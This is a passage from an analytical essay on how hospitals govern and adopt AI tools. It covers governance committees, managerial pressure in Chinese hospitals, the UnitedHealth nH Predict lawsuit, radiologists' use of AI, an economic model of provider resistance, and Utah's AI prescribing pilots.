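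North Country Hospital, a small critical access hospital in Newport, Vermont, set up a committee to make AI adoption safer, more transparent and more useful, according to Batchelder and Dale (2026), who write as insiders. They stress that it was not meant to slow innovation. They want trustees and senior leaders to make sure that the hospital can evaluate tools, approve appropriate uses, monitor results and explain its decisions. Involving the board could give a small hospital's committee more authority than a volunteer group in a large hospital has, because fewer layers of management separate it from the board. But board involvement would not provide the data scientist or the number of patients needed to test a tool properly.

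National guidance may leave more hospitals with AI committees they can't use effectively. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI now call on each hospital to set up a formal structure for governing AI. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary on their advice, notes that this requires a multidisciplinary committee led by executives with AI expertise, and that continuous monitoring may be among the most expensive parts. Large academic centres have the capacity to do this. A rural hospital could comply by appointing three busy people to a committee that meets quarterly and approves whatever the EHR vendor supplies.

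Joining a health system gives a hospital more expertise, but it can move the power to refuse an AI tool further from the hospital. The survey question covers accountability at either the hospital or its health system, so a hospital can name a committee at headquarters in another city. Headquarters may test the tool better than the hospital could. If the test misses a local problem, the hospital's doctors and nurses need a way to reopen a decision they did not make.

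### Whether governance changes anything

Supporters of governance often claim that it increases trust and so helps staff to adopt AI, which is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a review of ways to prevent and monitor bias, makes this claim and also notes that suitable governance frameworks are not yet widespread.

In *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions*, Al-Shahrani, Alharbi and Alqurashi (2026) surveyed 119 doctors, nurses, administrators, students and other staff, and estimated how strongly nine factors were associated with the intention to adopt AI. Ethical governance had a coefficient of 0.094, which was not statistically significant. Knowledge of AI had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.505, and perceived risk had a significant coefficient of −0.185.

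This result provides very little evidence about committees. The survey measured ethical governance by asking whether respondents agreed that AI should be explainable, that fairness is essential, and that clear ethical guidelines increase trust. About 80% agreed with each statement, so there was little variation to predict anything with. More importantly, the statements are about what people expect from AI, and a respondent whose hospital had no oversight could agree with all three. With only 119 respondents, the study could also easily have missed a small effect.

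The outcome is also a problem, because Al-Shahrani and colleagues measured intention with a single item, "Worries that AI might replace human experts reduce my willingness to use AI". Agreeing with it signals reluctance, yet they interpret the average score of 3.48 out of 5 as cautious readiness to adopt. If they did not reverse the scores, a positive coefficient would mean that a factor was associated with more worry about AI. In the more informative written answers, respondents named unclear liability and missing regulation among the main barriers, and one asked whether the doctor, the hospital or the technology company would be responsible for a wrong diagnosis. They seem to care about clear responsibility, an aspect of governance that the three statements hardly captured.

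The American survey is more useful because it covers what hospitals do. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that already used generative AI in 2024 with those that planned to within a year. Among these, hospitals that had carried out all three checks on most or all of their predictive models were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be using generative AI already than those that had carried out only one check. This is consistent with careful hospitals taking longer over new tools.

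However, hospitals with all three checks do not appear to have rejected generative AI. Before adjustment for other factors, 20% of them neither used it nor planned to within a year, almost the same as the 21% of hospitals with one check. They were adopting it later, with 40% already using it, compared with 61% of hospitals with one check. A delay can be valuable if the hospital uses it for testing, but the survey does not show how hospitals used the time. The study also cannot establish that checking caused the delay. The comparison group is small, since only about a tenth of hospitals with predictive models had carried out exactly one check. Hospitals that had carried out none were also slower, probably for lack of staff and money, and the data come from a single year.

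The market research company Black Book claims in a press release, *AI Governance Helps Hospitals Turn Stalled Pilots Into Fast-Track ROI*, that health systems with an AI governance council are more than twice as likely to make a positive return within 12 months of a pilot. The council may have contributed little, because richer and better-managed systems are more likely both to have one and to profit from their projects. Financial return is also a poor measure of ethical governance, because a committee should stop an unfair tool even if it is profitable.

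None of these studies measured whether patients did better. Large health systems could find out by giving some of their hospitals a committee with the power to refuse tools, and giving the others one a year later. They could then compare how many tools each group stopped or changed, how many false alarms staff received and how often a tool contributed to harm. They would also need to count the good tools that the committees delayed or refused.

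## How managers get staff to use AI

After the oversight committee approves a tool, managers still have to get staff to use it. They can explain its benefits and train people, reward those who use it, or require staff to report how often they use it. They can also set targets, change staffing so that the tool does work people used to do, or build it into a step that staff cannot skip. A doctor can attend training and go back to the old method the next day, but software that opens with every patient's record is much harder to avoid. Managers learn very little from usage figures when staff have to use a tool, whereas low use of an optional tool is a sign that something is wrong with it.

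### Training and pressure in three Chinese hospitals

Sun's study of three hospitals in China, the source of the earlier examples of the six bases of power, compares these methods across four tools from iFlytek, a company best known for voice recognition. A provincial university hospital in Hefei used all four: a reception robot that answers patients' questions, a voice system that transcribes doctors' speech for the record, software that helps radiologists read scans, and a diagnostic tool that lists possible diseases with a probability for each. A military hospital in Beijing had the robot and the voice system, and a community hospital in Hefei had the voice system and the diagnostic tool. The hospitals introduced them in 2017 and 2018, well before generative AI. Besides the 29 interviews, Sun carried out ten observations totalling just under eight hours.

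The voice system spread mainly through training and personal help. Sun calls this reliance on knowledge and help the "expert strategy". One doctor at the university hospital said that after the training sessions doctors still could not adapt to the new way of working and tended to go back to the old one. A colleague started "the real use of it" with help from an employee of the vendor, iFlytek, who sat in the doctor's office for several months. At the community hospital, vendor staff dropped in to chat and ask why doctors were not using the system. The military hospital was more distant from the vendor, and its doctors usually met iFlytek's staff at formal meetings.

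Managers and the vendor pushed doctors harder to use the diagnostic and imaging tools. Sun links these tools to the vendor's prizes and to weekly meetings where doctors reported on their use. The meetings ran for several months, and heads of department attended. According to an iFlytek employee, doctors who had not used the tools "have nothing to report", which put pressure on them. Some young doctors became involved because their supervisor had a research project with the company, and they collected and labelled data to train its imaging software. Junior doctors are badly placed to refuse such a task. Sun calls this the "boss strategy".

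Sun attributes the difference to a tool's "learning algorithm ability", which depends on the volume, speed, quality and variety of the data it needs. In Sun's account, doctors can understand a simple tool once somebody shows them how it works, but they need to help develop a more advanced one. Hospital managers arrange that collaboration, so Sun concludes that the influence on doctors then comes mainly from their superiors.

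### Sophistication or extra work

The extra work these tools created better explains the pressure, because doctors notice extra typing but don't see how much data went into training the software. Both the diagnostic tool and the imaging tool required doctors to enter data by hand. The diagnostic tool was not connected to the hospital's record system, so doctors had to enter the information twice, and one at the community hospital said they would not use it on days with many patients. The voice system, by contrast, was supposed to reduce typing. The sophisticated tools were also the ones that added work, and with one vendor and three hospitals, Sun could not separate the effect of sophistication from that of extra work.

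A hospital could test this by connecting the diagnostic tool to its records and ending the weekly reports. If doctors kept using the tool, the burden was probably the problem. If they stopped, Sun's explanation would look stronger. This matters because a manager who believes that advanced tools need pressure will organise meetings when it might be better to pay for the connection.

Methods and tools also match less neatly than Sun's two strategies imply. The paper quotes an iFlytek employee's account of the prizes twice, and in one version the prizes were meant to encourage patients as well as doctors. The robot, one of the simple tools, was the only tool that patients used, so the prizes may have covered it too. The description of the weekly meetings also refers to "AI products" in general.

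Both accounts come from iFlytek's staff, who made up ten of the 24 interviewees. Only six interviewees were doctors, and one of them said nobody would punish a doctor for not using the tools. The vendor's employees had some incentive to believe their campaigns worked, and Sun gives no usage figures to show whether they did. The study is good evidence of the methods managers and vendors tried, but weak evidence of which ones succeeded.

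The weekly meetings may have been better used to learn about problems with the tools. Doctors reported problems there as well as how often they had used the tools, so department heads could have heard about the double data entry from the people doing it. Managers need to know why doctors stop using a tool, and if they only track how often it is used, doctors may open the software just to have something to report.

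### Taking away the alternative

At the university hospital, the vendor and managers also changed staffing to get patients to use the reception robot. An iFlytek employee told Sun that the company had suggested a "no-nurse day" on Saturdays, with nurses kept out of the lobby, and that hospital managers had supported the idea. One or two people from the company watched while the robot served patients.

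The stated aim was to improve patients' acceptance of the robot, but the arrangement could not show whether they accepted it, because use would have gone up on Saturdays even if every patient had preferred a nurse. The hospital could have learned more by leaving a nurse in the lobby and counting how many people chose the robot. The robot may well have been useful, since one patient at the university hospital said it had become smarter and one in Beijing said it made seeing a doctor easier and quicker. Sun interviewed only three patients and no nurses, so the study does not record what the people most affected thought of the Saturday arrangement.

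A hospital can pressure its doctors to use AI without announcing anything. If it buys an ambient scribe and then lays off its medical typists, doctors can still refuse the scribe, but they will have to type every note themselves.

### What Chinese doctors think of promotion

A much larger study seems to support a strong role for managers. Shi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice Among Chinese Physicians*, surveyed 4,024 doctors in 29 of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions between January and April 2024. They asked six yes-or-no questions about willingness to use AI for purposes such as writing records, reading scans and planning treatment, and about 90% answered yes to at least five.

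The researchers then trained a machine learning model to predict which doctors would be in this willing group. Its most influential input was an item about hospitals promoting AI, ahead of the belief that AI improves patients' outcomes. Shi and colleagues conclude that a hospital's endorsement matters more than individual factors, and they recommend that hospitals set up governance committees and secure their leaders' commitment before introducing AI.

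This conclusion does not follow from the question, which asked doctors how far they agreed that "Hospitals should actively promote the use of AI medical tools". It measures what doctors think hospitals ought to do, not what their own hospitals have done. Doctors who are keen to use AI will naturally agree, and the result may show little more than this. To learn whether promotion works, researchers would have to compare doctors in hospitals that promote AI with similar doctors in hospitals that do not.

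The effect was also small, with a doctor's answer to this item changing the model's prediction by roughly two percentage points on average. So many doctors were willing that there was little variation to explain. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that saying one would use a tool is different from using it. Their sample also overrepresented senior doctors and big hospitals. About 73% held senior titles, compared with around 35% nationally, and 77% worked in tertiary hospitals, the highest level, compared with 52% nationally.

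In the survey, doctors who expected AI to be easy to use were no more willing to use it than others, which appears to conflict with what happened in Hefei. But the questions were about AI tools in general, and answering them did not involve entering a patient's details twice. Ease of use probably matters more when doctors are using a particular tool while patients wait.

### Targets and the nH Predict lawsuit

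Targets can put more pressure on staff than meetings or prizes, particularly when the target is agreement with the software. The best-documented dispute over such a target involves the insurer UnitedHealth, which sells Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of Medicare. Its subsidiary naviHealth (renamed Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*) developed nH Predict. The tool estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with a database of about six million earlier patients.

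According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, the news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth's internal documents set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays that year within 1% of the days the tool projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, whatever the patient's own doctor had advised. Potter is a critic of the insurance industry and is retelling STAT's work, but the court has since ordered the company to produce records that should show how it judged its staff.

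If the 1% applied to each patient, staff could extend a projected 20-day stay by less than five hours. If it applied to the average across a staff member's patients, there would be more room, but keeping one patient three days longer would mean cutting about three days from other patients' stays. Either way, a target like this makes the software look accurate because staff bring stays into line with its estimates, so nobody could use the length of stays to check whether the estimates were right.

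The lead plaintiff in the lawsuit is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed with the decision and paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In their complaint, filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, the plaintiffs allege that about 90% of such denials were overturned on appeal, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

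The lawsuit bases its widely quoted "90% error rate" on the first figure, but that figure is the share of appeals that succeeded, not the share of decisions that were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure cannot be applied to everyone else. It is also not very unusual, since Potter reports that patients won more than 80% of their appeals against private Medicare plans generally in 2023. The second figure is more worrying, if correct, because it would mean that hardly anyone outside the company was checking its decisions.

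UnitedHealth disputes that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. When the plaintiffs asked for records of the tool's development and the names of the people involved, the company objected that these requests rested on a "faulty premise" about its use. The company asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the tool had replaced the company's medical directors, who are doctors, in the named patients' cases, but the court refused. Even if the company is right that a doctor issued every denial, the tool could still have influenced those decisions. The coordinators who recommend how long a stay should last could have followed its estimate to protect their jobs, and the doctor would then have reviewed a recommendation that the tool had already shaped.

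*UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* (Clough, 2025) reports that a judge allowed part of the case against UnitedHealth to continue on 13 February 2025. He dismissed several claims because federal law overrides the state laws behind them. The surviving claims are that UnitedHealth broke its contracts and its duty of good faith under them, because its documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

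In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over many records (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). They include documents on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations, going back to November 2017, before it used the nH Predict tool. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, the savings it expected, and what its internal AI Review Board did to oversee the tool. It does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data.

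The order cites an October 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but the company adopted naviHealth's services and the tool together, so the increase cannot be attributed to the software alone.

The case is still some way from a verdict. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts do not reopen prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs replied in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company had known for more than two years about their claim for overpaid premiums. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had not decided whether the case could go ahead as a class action for all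 affected members, and its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence on that question. No court had yet ruled on whether nH Predict made the decisions or only informed them.

A hospital could make a similar mistake with a tool that predicts when patients will be ready to go home, or by rating doctors on how often they accept a recommendation. A safer target would be the result the hospital wants, such as how quickly patients with sepsis get antibiotics. Staff could then ignore the tool when it was wrong without being marked down.

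### Who gets the time a scribe saves

Managers usually have less need to push doctors to use ambient scribes, because many doctors dislike typing notes. Deciding how to use the time saved is harder. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems embed AI into enterprise strategy* describes health system leaders who face burnout, too much documentation, tight margins and growing demand for appointments, and who increasingly present AI as an answer to all four. A scribe may help with any of these, but a doctor cannot use the same minutes both to go home earlier and to see another patient.

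Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and an AI scribe saves one minute on each note. That frees 20 minutes, enough for one more short appointment. If the manager adds the appointment, the doctor ends the day at the same time, with one more patient's test results and messages to deal with later. If the doctor used to write notes at home in the evening, the scribe frees no time during the clinic, so the extra appointment makes it run longer.

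American hospital leaders do not report that AI has led to many extra appointments. In *AI ROI slower than promised, leaders say* (Jeffries, 2025), Becker's Hospital Review asked chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software, how the returns on AI compared with the marketing. David Whitling of Boulder Community Health in Colorado said that its data showed only modest time savings, probably because clinicians used the time for other patient care tasks. He thought that health systems that had counted on seeing more patients had "likely been disappointed". Joseph Evans of Sentara Health in Virginia had not seen the promised gains in efficiency either, but said that lighter documentation was reducing burnout and making clinicians more satisfied with their work.

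Other answers suggest that hospitals still hope scribes will bring in money. Usman Akhtar of Virginia Hospital Center listed among the benefits small improvements in "coding capture", which means recording more of the care that the hospital can bill for. Clay Callison of the University of Tennessee Medical Center said that scribes might improve patients' access to care, but he thought the larger benefit was to clinicians' quality of life. Neal Chawla of WakeMed in North Carolina said that it was hard to connect getting home on time to a line in the budget. That could matter a good deal to doctors, because a finance director looking for a return can measure extra visits much more easily than time at home.

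These remarks come from a dozen executives, many of whom probably helped introduce the tools. They are not measurements, and Becker's Hospital Review did not ask clinicians. Mark Mabus of Parkview Health in Indiana pointed out that many early claims about generative AI came from carefully selected pilot groups that did not represent other clinicians. To find out who gets any time saved, a hospital would need to record appointments per session and the hours doctors spend on records outside working hours, before and after the scribe is introduced. It could also state in the approval how it will divide that time. Otherwise the managers who control the appointment schedule can take the time later without a new decision.

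### Executives' plans and clinical leaders' doubts

In *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren't sold*, Dyrda (2026) reports that chief medical officers, chief nursing officers and chief medical information officers at major US health systems said investment in AI was outpacing "strategic discipline" and that the gap was growing. In a companion article published two days later, *5 self-inflicted AI wounds health systems make*, clinical leaders identified five recurring strategic failures that they thought put patient safety and financial returns at risk.

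HealthLeaders, a trade magazine, had made a similar criticism in February, describing executives racing to adopt AI while governance, strategy and staff readiness lagged. Scott Arnold, the chief digital and innovation officer at Tampa General Hospital in Florida, told the magazine, "We're not a software company or a technology company." In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems urge realism as AI hype meets the C-suite*, Rohit Chandra, the Cleveland Clinic's chief digital officer, said it was important to remind leaders that AI was still an emerging and costly technology.

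Trade magazines tend to seek out strong opinions, and these articles do not show how many clinical leaders share them. The critics also have an interest in the outcome, because in calling for more discipline they are partly asking for more say over the budget. But they are executives too, so the disagreement is not simply between managers and clinicians.

Clinical leaders' doubts matter because executives rely on them to persuade other staff. Everett Weiss, the medical director for health informatics at Rochester Regional Health in New York, said at a conference covered by Healthcare Dive that doctors might not understand how AI arrives at its recommendations. A chief nursing officer who thinks a tool was a poor choice will struggle to reassure nurses about it, and executives may then be tempted to use targets or compulsory workflow steps instead.

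Matthew Shafiroff, the chief medical information officer at White Plains Hospital in New York, told Becker's Hospital Review that without work to prepare staff, "even great AI will sit unused". He is probably right, but staff may also avoid AI because it is bad. The doctors in Hefei who avoided the diagnostic tool on busy days had a good reason, and a manager would have needed to ask them about it before deciding whether to train them, press them to use the tool or fix the software.

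## How doctors accept, resist and limit AI

Doctors have more ways than other staff to influence whether and how an AI tool is used after managers introduce it. A respected doctor can persuade colleagues who would ignore a manager to adopt it. A doctor who distrusts it can decline to use it or overrule its advice, and a head of department can ask IT to switch it off. Outside the hospital, specialty societies write guidelines on how their members should use AI, and they lobby regulators and insurers over which tasks it may perform. Lobbying has the widest effect because it can lead to rules that apply to every hospital, such as a requirement that a radiologist sign every report.

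### Three departments at one hospital

One of the most detailed accounts of doctors using AI predates generative tools. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists at an American teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours watching the radiologists work, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews.

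The chest department looked for lung cancer on CT scans and the breast department looked for cancer on mammograms. The paediatric department estimated children's bone age from an X-ray of the hand, which helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. Each department had an AI tool that had performed about as well as radiologists in published studies, but none of the tools gave reasons for their results. Radiologists formed their own opinion before they looked at the tool's result, and in most cases the two differed.

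Only the chest radiologists regularly changed their minds. When the tool marked a spot they had not reported, they zoomed in, adjusted the contrast and compared the area with older scans. One of them found three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his report. Lebovitz and colleagues call this kind of checking "AI interrogation".

The breast radiologists usually glanced at the AI tool's marks and dismissed them. They each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on each one, and the tool kept flagging harmless deposits that had not changed for years. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. The paediatric radiologists had an easier task, since they only had to match the X-ray to standard images in a textbook, one for each year of age. Their tool gave its answer in years and months, and they could not work out how it reached that precision.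 When they disagreed with it, they looked at the X-ray and the textbook again, and rarely changed their estimate.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things made the difference: whether the tool reduced the radiologists' doubts, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could check it against. For example, a CT scan offers hundreds of images, while a hand X-ray offers only one. The explanation is sensible, but the three departments differed in all these respects at once, so the study cannot show which mattered most. Urbanside also had some control over the outcome, since it could have installed a feature of the bone-age software that showed which parts of the X-ray most affected the estimate, but had not.

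The study did not follow patients long enough to show whether the radiologists were right to ignore the tools. The evidence for using AI with mammograms has since improved. In Sweden's MASAI trial, reported in 2023, using AI to decide which mammograms needed two readers rather than one cut the number of readings by 44% and detected at least as many cancers. Radiologists who learned to dismiss an older tool may therefore need a reason to reconsider AI, and results from their own hospital would probably persuade them better than another training session.

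More recent interviews suggest that doctors still want to be able to question a tool. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 interviews with professionals and researchers, six of them in medicine. One medical participant said that doctors were used to discussing second opinions with colleagues, whereas many AI tools give a single recommendation and no chance to reply. Participants spoke more warmly of chatbots, which answer follow-up questions. But a chatbot can give a fluent reason for a wrong answer, so a doctor who questions it still needs other evidence, as the chest radiologists had.

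### A model of doctors' income

All three tools at Urbanside left the radiologist to write the report. Professional bodies have resisted AI that would take over that task. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the Food and Drug Administration that they supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that interprets scans without a doctor's confirmation, even if the AI only identified normal scans.

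*When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) offers an economic explanation for this pattern. In its model, providers (doctors and the practices that bill for them) earn a fee for each review, such as a written report on a chest X-ray. A payer, such as Medicare or a private insurer, decides in what share of cases to pay for care that uses AI, and how many paid reviews must accompany it. Providers can influence the payer through lobbying, advisory roles or public campaigns. The model assumes that fees stay the same as AI improves and that everyone knows how good the AI is.

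For each case that switches to AI, the providers' gain is

s = B − θx

where B is the money they save because AI helps with part of the work, θ is their profit on one review (the fee minus the value of the doctor's time), and x is the number of paid reviews that AI replaces.

AI can help with a task while it still makes mistakes, because a doctor will catch them, but it can replace the doctor's report only when it is accurate enough to work unchecked. The savings therefore come early and the lost fees later. Fooken and colleagues capture this by assuming that, as AI improves, it saves providers less for each additional review it replaces. Better AI makes providers better off as long as that saving is larger than θ, the profit they lose on each review. After that point their gain shrinks, and they turn against AI if the total profit they lose on reviews exceeds their total savings. This may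 never happen if AI replaces few reviews.

### A worked example

Suppose a radiology practice charges $40 for a report that takes $20 worth of the radiologist's time, so its profit is $20. AI that takes measurements and prepares images saves the practice $10 a scan. These figures keep the proportions in Fooken and colleagues' example. The last column shows what happens if a hospital, not the radiologists, keeps the saving on scans the AI reads alone.

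| Share of reports AI replaces | Saving per scan | Profit lost per scan | Practice's gain | Radiologists' gain if the hospital keeps the saving on AI-only scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $0 | +$10 | +$10 |
| 40% | $10 | $8 | +$2 | −$2 |
| All | $10 | $20 | −$10 | −$20 |

The practice supports AI until it replaces half of the reports. If the hospital keeps the savings from AI-only scans, the radiologists oppose AI once it replaces a third. A hospital that wants radiologists to accept such a tool might therefore do better to share the savings than to argue with them about progress.

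Patients lose when the payer takes the practice's interests into account. Suppose the payer will give up a dollar of benefit to patients if providers gain at least 75 cents. Benefit means the money value of better health minus what patients pay through taxes and premiums. Once AI can replace every report, each scan that switches to AI costs the practice $10, so the payer approves AI only where patients gain at least $10 ÷ 0.75, or $13.33.

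With 10,000 scans a year and Fooken and colleagues' other figures, patients would do best if AI handled 6,250 scans, but the payer approves AI for only 4,583. Patients would have gained between nothing and $13.33 from each of the other 1,667, so they lose about $11,100 in total. This loss grows as AI improves. When AI has just begun to cost the practice money, the payer turns down AI only for scans on which patients would have gained a few cents.

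The payer may also be able to decide how many reports a radiologist must still write. One or two unnecessary reports cost patients very little, because the health benefit nearly covers the fee, but the practice earns its full $20 profit on each. So the payer can win the practice's support by requiring more reports than patients need. In the example, it approves AI for 4,861 scans and requires about 810 extra reports. Patients' loss from missing out on AI falls to about $7,700, but the extra reports cost them about $10,800 more than they are worth, so their total loss rises to about $18,500. Fooken and colleagues therefore suggest that a body that providers cannot influence should set the review requirement. In their main example, this costs patients less at every level of AI ability, but the result can reverse if doctors keep none of the savings from scans that AI reads alone.

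Influence can also lead to overuse of AI. As long as AI only assists, the practice gains from it, so the payer extends it to scans where patients would be better off without it. Fooken and colleagues give the example of older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Its use spread after Medicare began to pay for it in 2001, although large studies found that it did not make diagnosis more accurate.

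### Money, safety and judgement

The model is useful for thinking about who gains from a rule, but it contains no data on what motivates doctors, and Fooken and colleagues say their examples do not attribute motives to anyone. Several of the model's assumptions are also doubtful in practice.

At Urbanside, AI tools took radiologists extra time in all three departments, which undermines the assumption that AI assistance saves providers money. The chest radiologists still valued their tool, while the breast and paediatric radiologists ignored theirs, even though none of the tools threatened to replace their reports. Income explains neither reaction. The radiologists seem to have cared more about whether the tool helped them reach a diagnosis they could defend.

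The profit on a review also depends on what else the doctor could do with the time. A radiologist with a queue of scans loses hardly any income when AI takes one report, because the next one pays as much. Demand for radiologists does not seem to be falling. Knowable Magazine reports that their number should grow by 26% or more over the next three decades. Danish hospital doctors earn a salary based on hours, so AI that reports normal chest X-rays would not cost them a fee. Fooken and colleagues predict less opposition in such systems. Comparing salaried and fee-earning radiologists would be a good test of their theory.

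The most troublesome assumption is that everyone knows how good the AI is, because real disputes are often about its performance. The two radiology bodies argued in 2020 that performance could vary from one site to another, and experience with the first Epic sepsis model later showed that such worries can be justified. Fooken and colleagues count the precautionary value of reviews as part of what is best for patients, but nobody has measured how many reviews would be best. A radiology society that demands a doctor's signature on every scan would write the same letter whether it was protecting patients, fees or both.

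Some doctors also prefer their own judgement to an AI system's when they have nothing obvious to gain. In *Doctors' perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems*, Huang, Lim and colleagues (2024) gave 30 doctors in Singapore a hypothetical case in which an AI system recommended a narrow-spectrum antibiotic, which kills fewer kinds of bacteria. Half said they would prescribe a broad-spectrum drug instead, because they doubted that a system trained only on local patients would be reliable. Neither choice affects a doctor's income. The doctors may still be wrong, because broad-spectrum drugs encourage resistant bacteria, which harm other patients later.

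### Prescribing in Utah

Utah has let AI take over part of a task that the law reserves for doctors and other licensed prescribers. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a rule for one company for a limited time, but it needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the profession, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The first such scheme for prescribing, run by the start-up Doctronic, renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. It covers 190 common medicines but not painkillers, injectables or ADHD drugs, and a human doctor must have issued the first prescription, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

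The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter on 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the scheme. Eleven of its 14 members signed. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the scheme before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the board served "in an advisory capacity". It promised to involve the board more in future.

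The objections seem to be about more than money. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group with no fees to lose, warned that doctors would review cases only occasionally once the early ones were over. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, asked the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. Its members have an interest in the outcome, but the two groups raised much the same concern, and answering it well would require evidence on safety.

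Early figures are encouraging but limited. In the scheme's first five months, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A second doctor reviewed the cases the first had not approved, and in 97% of cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. This second review could only raise the approval rate, because it excluded renewals the first doctor had approved. A fairer test would also send a random sample of those renewals to a second doctor.

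In October 2026 Utah went further and allowed an AI app from Nolla Health to start a treatment. The app prescribes creams and other topical acne treatments to adults without an office visit, with prices starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI uses photographs of the face and answers to set questions, and it can choose only from treatments approved in advance. It does not treat severe acne or prescribe pills.

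Doctors' oversight loosens in three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026):

| Stage | Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions every day, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | No stated number | Reviews a sample every week |

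Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. If they disagreed with 4% in the second stage, about 20 patients would already have a prescription that a doctor would have changed. Most acne creams would do little harm, perhaps a few days of sore skin, but some are unsuitable in pregnancy. The first 100 cases are also too few to rule out rare errors, because even if doctors found no serious mistakes among them, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

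The Utah Department of Commerce sets a stricter test for another company, Legion, whose renewals must reach more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000 before monthly sampling begins. Nolla's 96% would probably fall short. The comparison is a little unfair, because good doctors are more likely to agree about renewing a blood pressure tablet than about which cream to prescribe for a patient's face.

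In Abbott's terms, the state has weakened doctors' jurisdiction in law, though only narrowly, before the matter has been settled in public opinion or at work. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months, does not endorse the product and bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm. Doctors check treatments instead of choosing them, and by the third stage they see only a sample. Some of these doctors also work for the company, including Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, who belongs to the team overseeing the scheme. Even if he is conscientious, the state should not rely on a company's own adviser to judge whether its product is ready for less supervision.

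Hospitals and clinics had no decision to make here, because patients buy the service directly. A dermatology department could reject AI prescribing for its own patients and still lose its simple acne cases to an app. Nolla hopes this will free dermatologists to see patients with more complex needs. Whether dermatologists welcome it probably depends on the length of their waiting lists, as with the radiologist's queue of scans.

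### Should doctors have a veto?

One argument for giving doctors a veto over AI in clinical work is that they see patients the developers did not plan for, and may notice that a tool is failing before this is visible in the data. They may also have to answer for mistakes made with a tool they did not choose. An advisory role can give doctors little influence. Utah's medical board, for example, heard about the first scheme only after the agreement was in place. If doctors can refuse, companies and officials have to consult them early and answer their objections.

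A profession with a veto can also use it to protect its income, and the patients who go without care have no say. Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, says AI will matter most when it helps people get care they would otherwise go without. He has a product to sell, but about one in three Americans lives in a health-care desert, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, and for a patient with no doctor nearby, an imperfect app may well be better than no treatment. Some limits that doctors defended on other professions later looked unnecessary. Fooken and colleagues cite American research in which relaxing the rules on nurse practitioners, who have advanced training, lowered prices and increased routine care. Another study found no sign of more deaths or complications after states stopped requiring doctors to supervise nurse anaesthetists. These studies do not show that AI is safe without supervision,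 because a single software fault can affect every patient who uses the software.

It is also unclear who would exercise the veto. At Urbanside, the chest radiologists would have fought to keep their tool, while the breast radiologists might happily have dropped theirs, so a specialty society that spoke for all of them would have misrepresented some of them.

A full veto for the profession therefore seems too strong, but advice that officials can ignore is too weak. Individual doctors should keep the right to overrule AI for their own patients, because they know the patient and their decision affects only that patient. For rules that apply to everyone, a better arrangement would let a professional body delay a tool for a fixed period if it published its reasons and said what evidence would satisfy it. People who earn nothing from the reviews or the tool would then make the final decision.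 In Utah, the board could have used this power to require doctors to keep approving every Doctronic renewal until independent doctors had checked a sample, and patients would still have had the service in the meantime.

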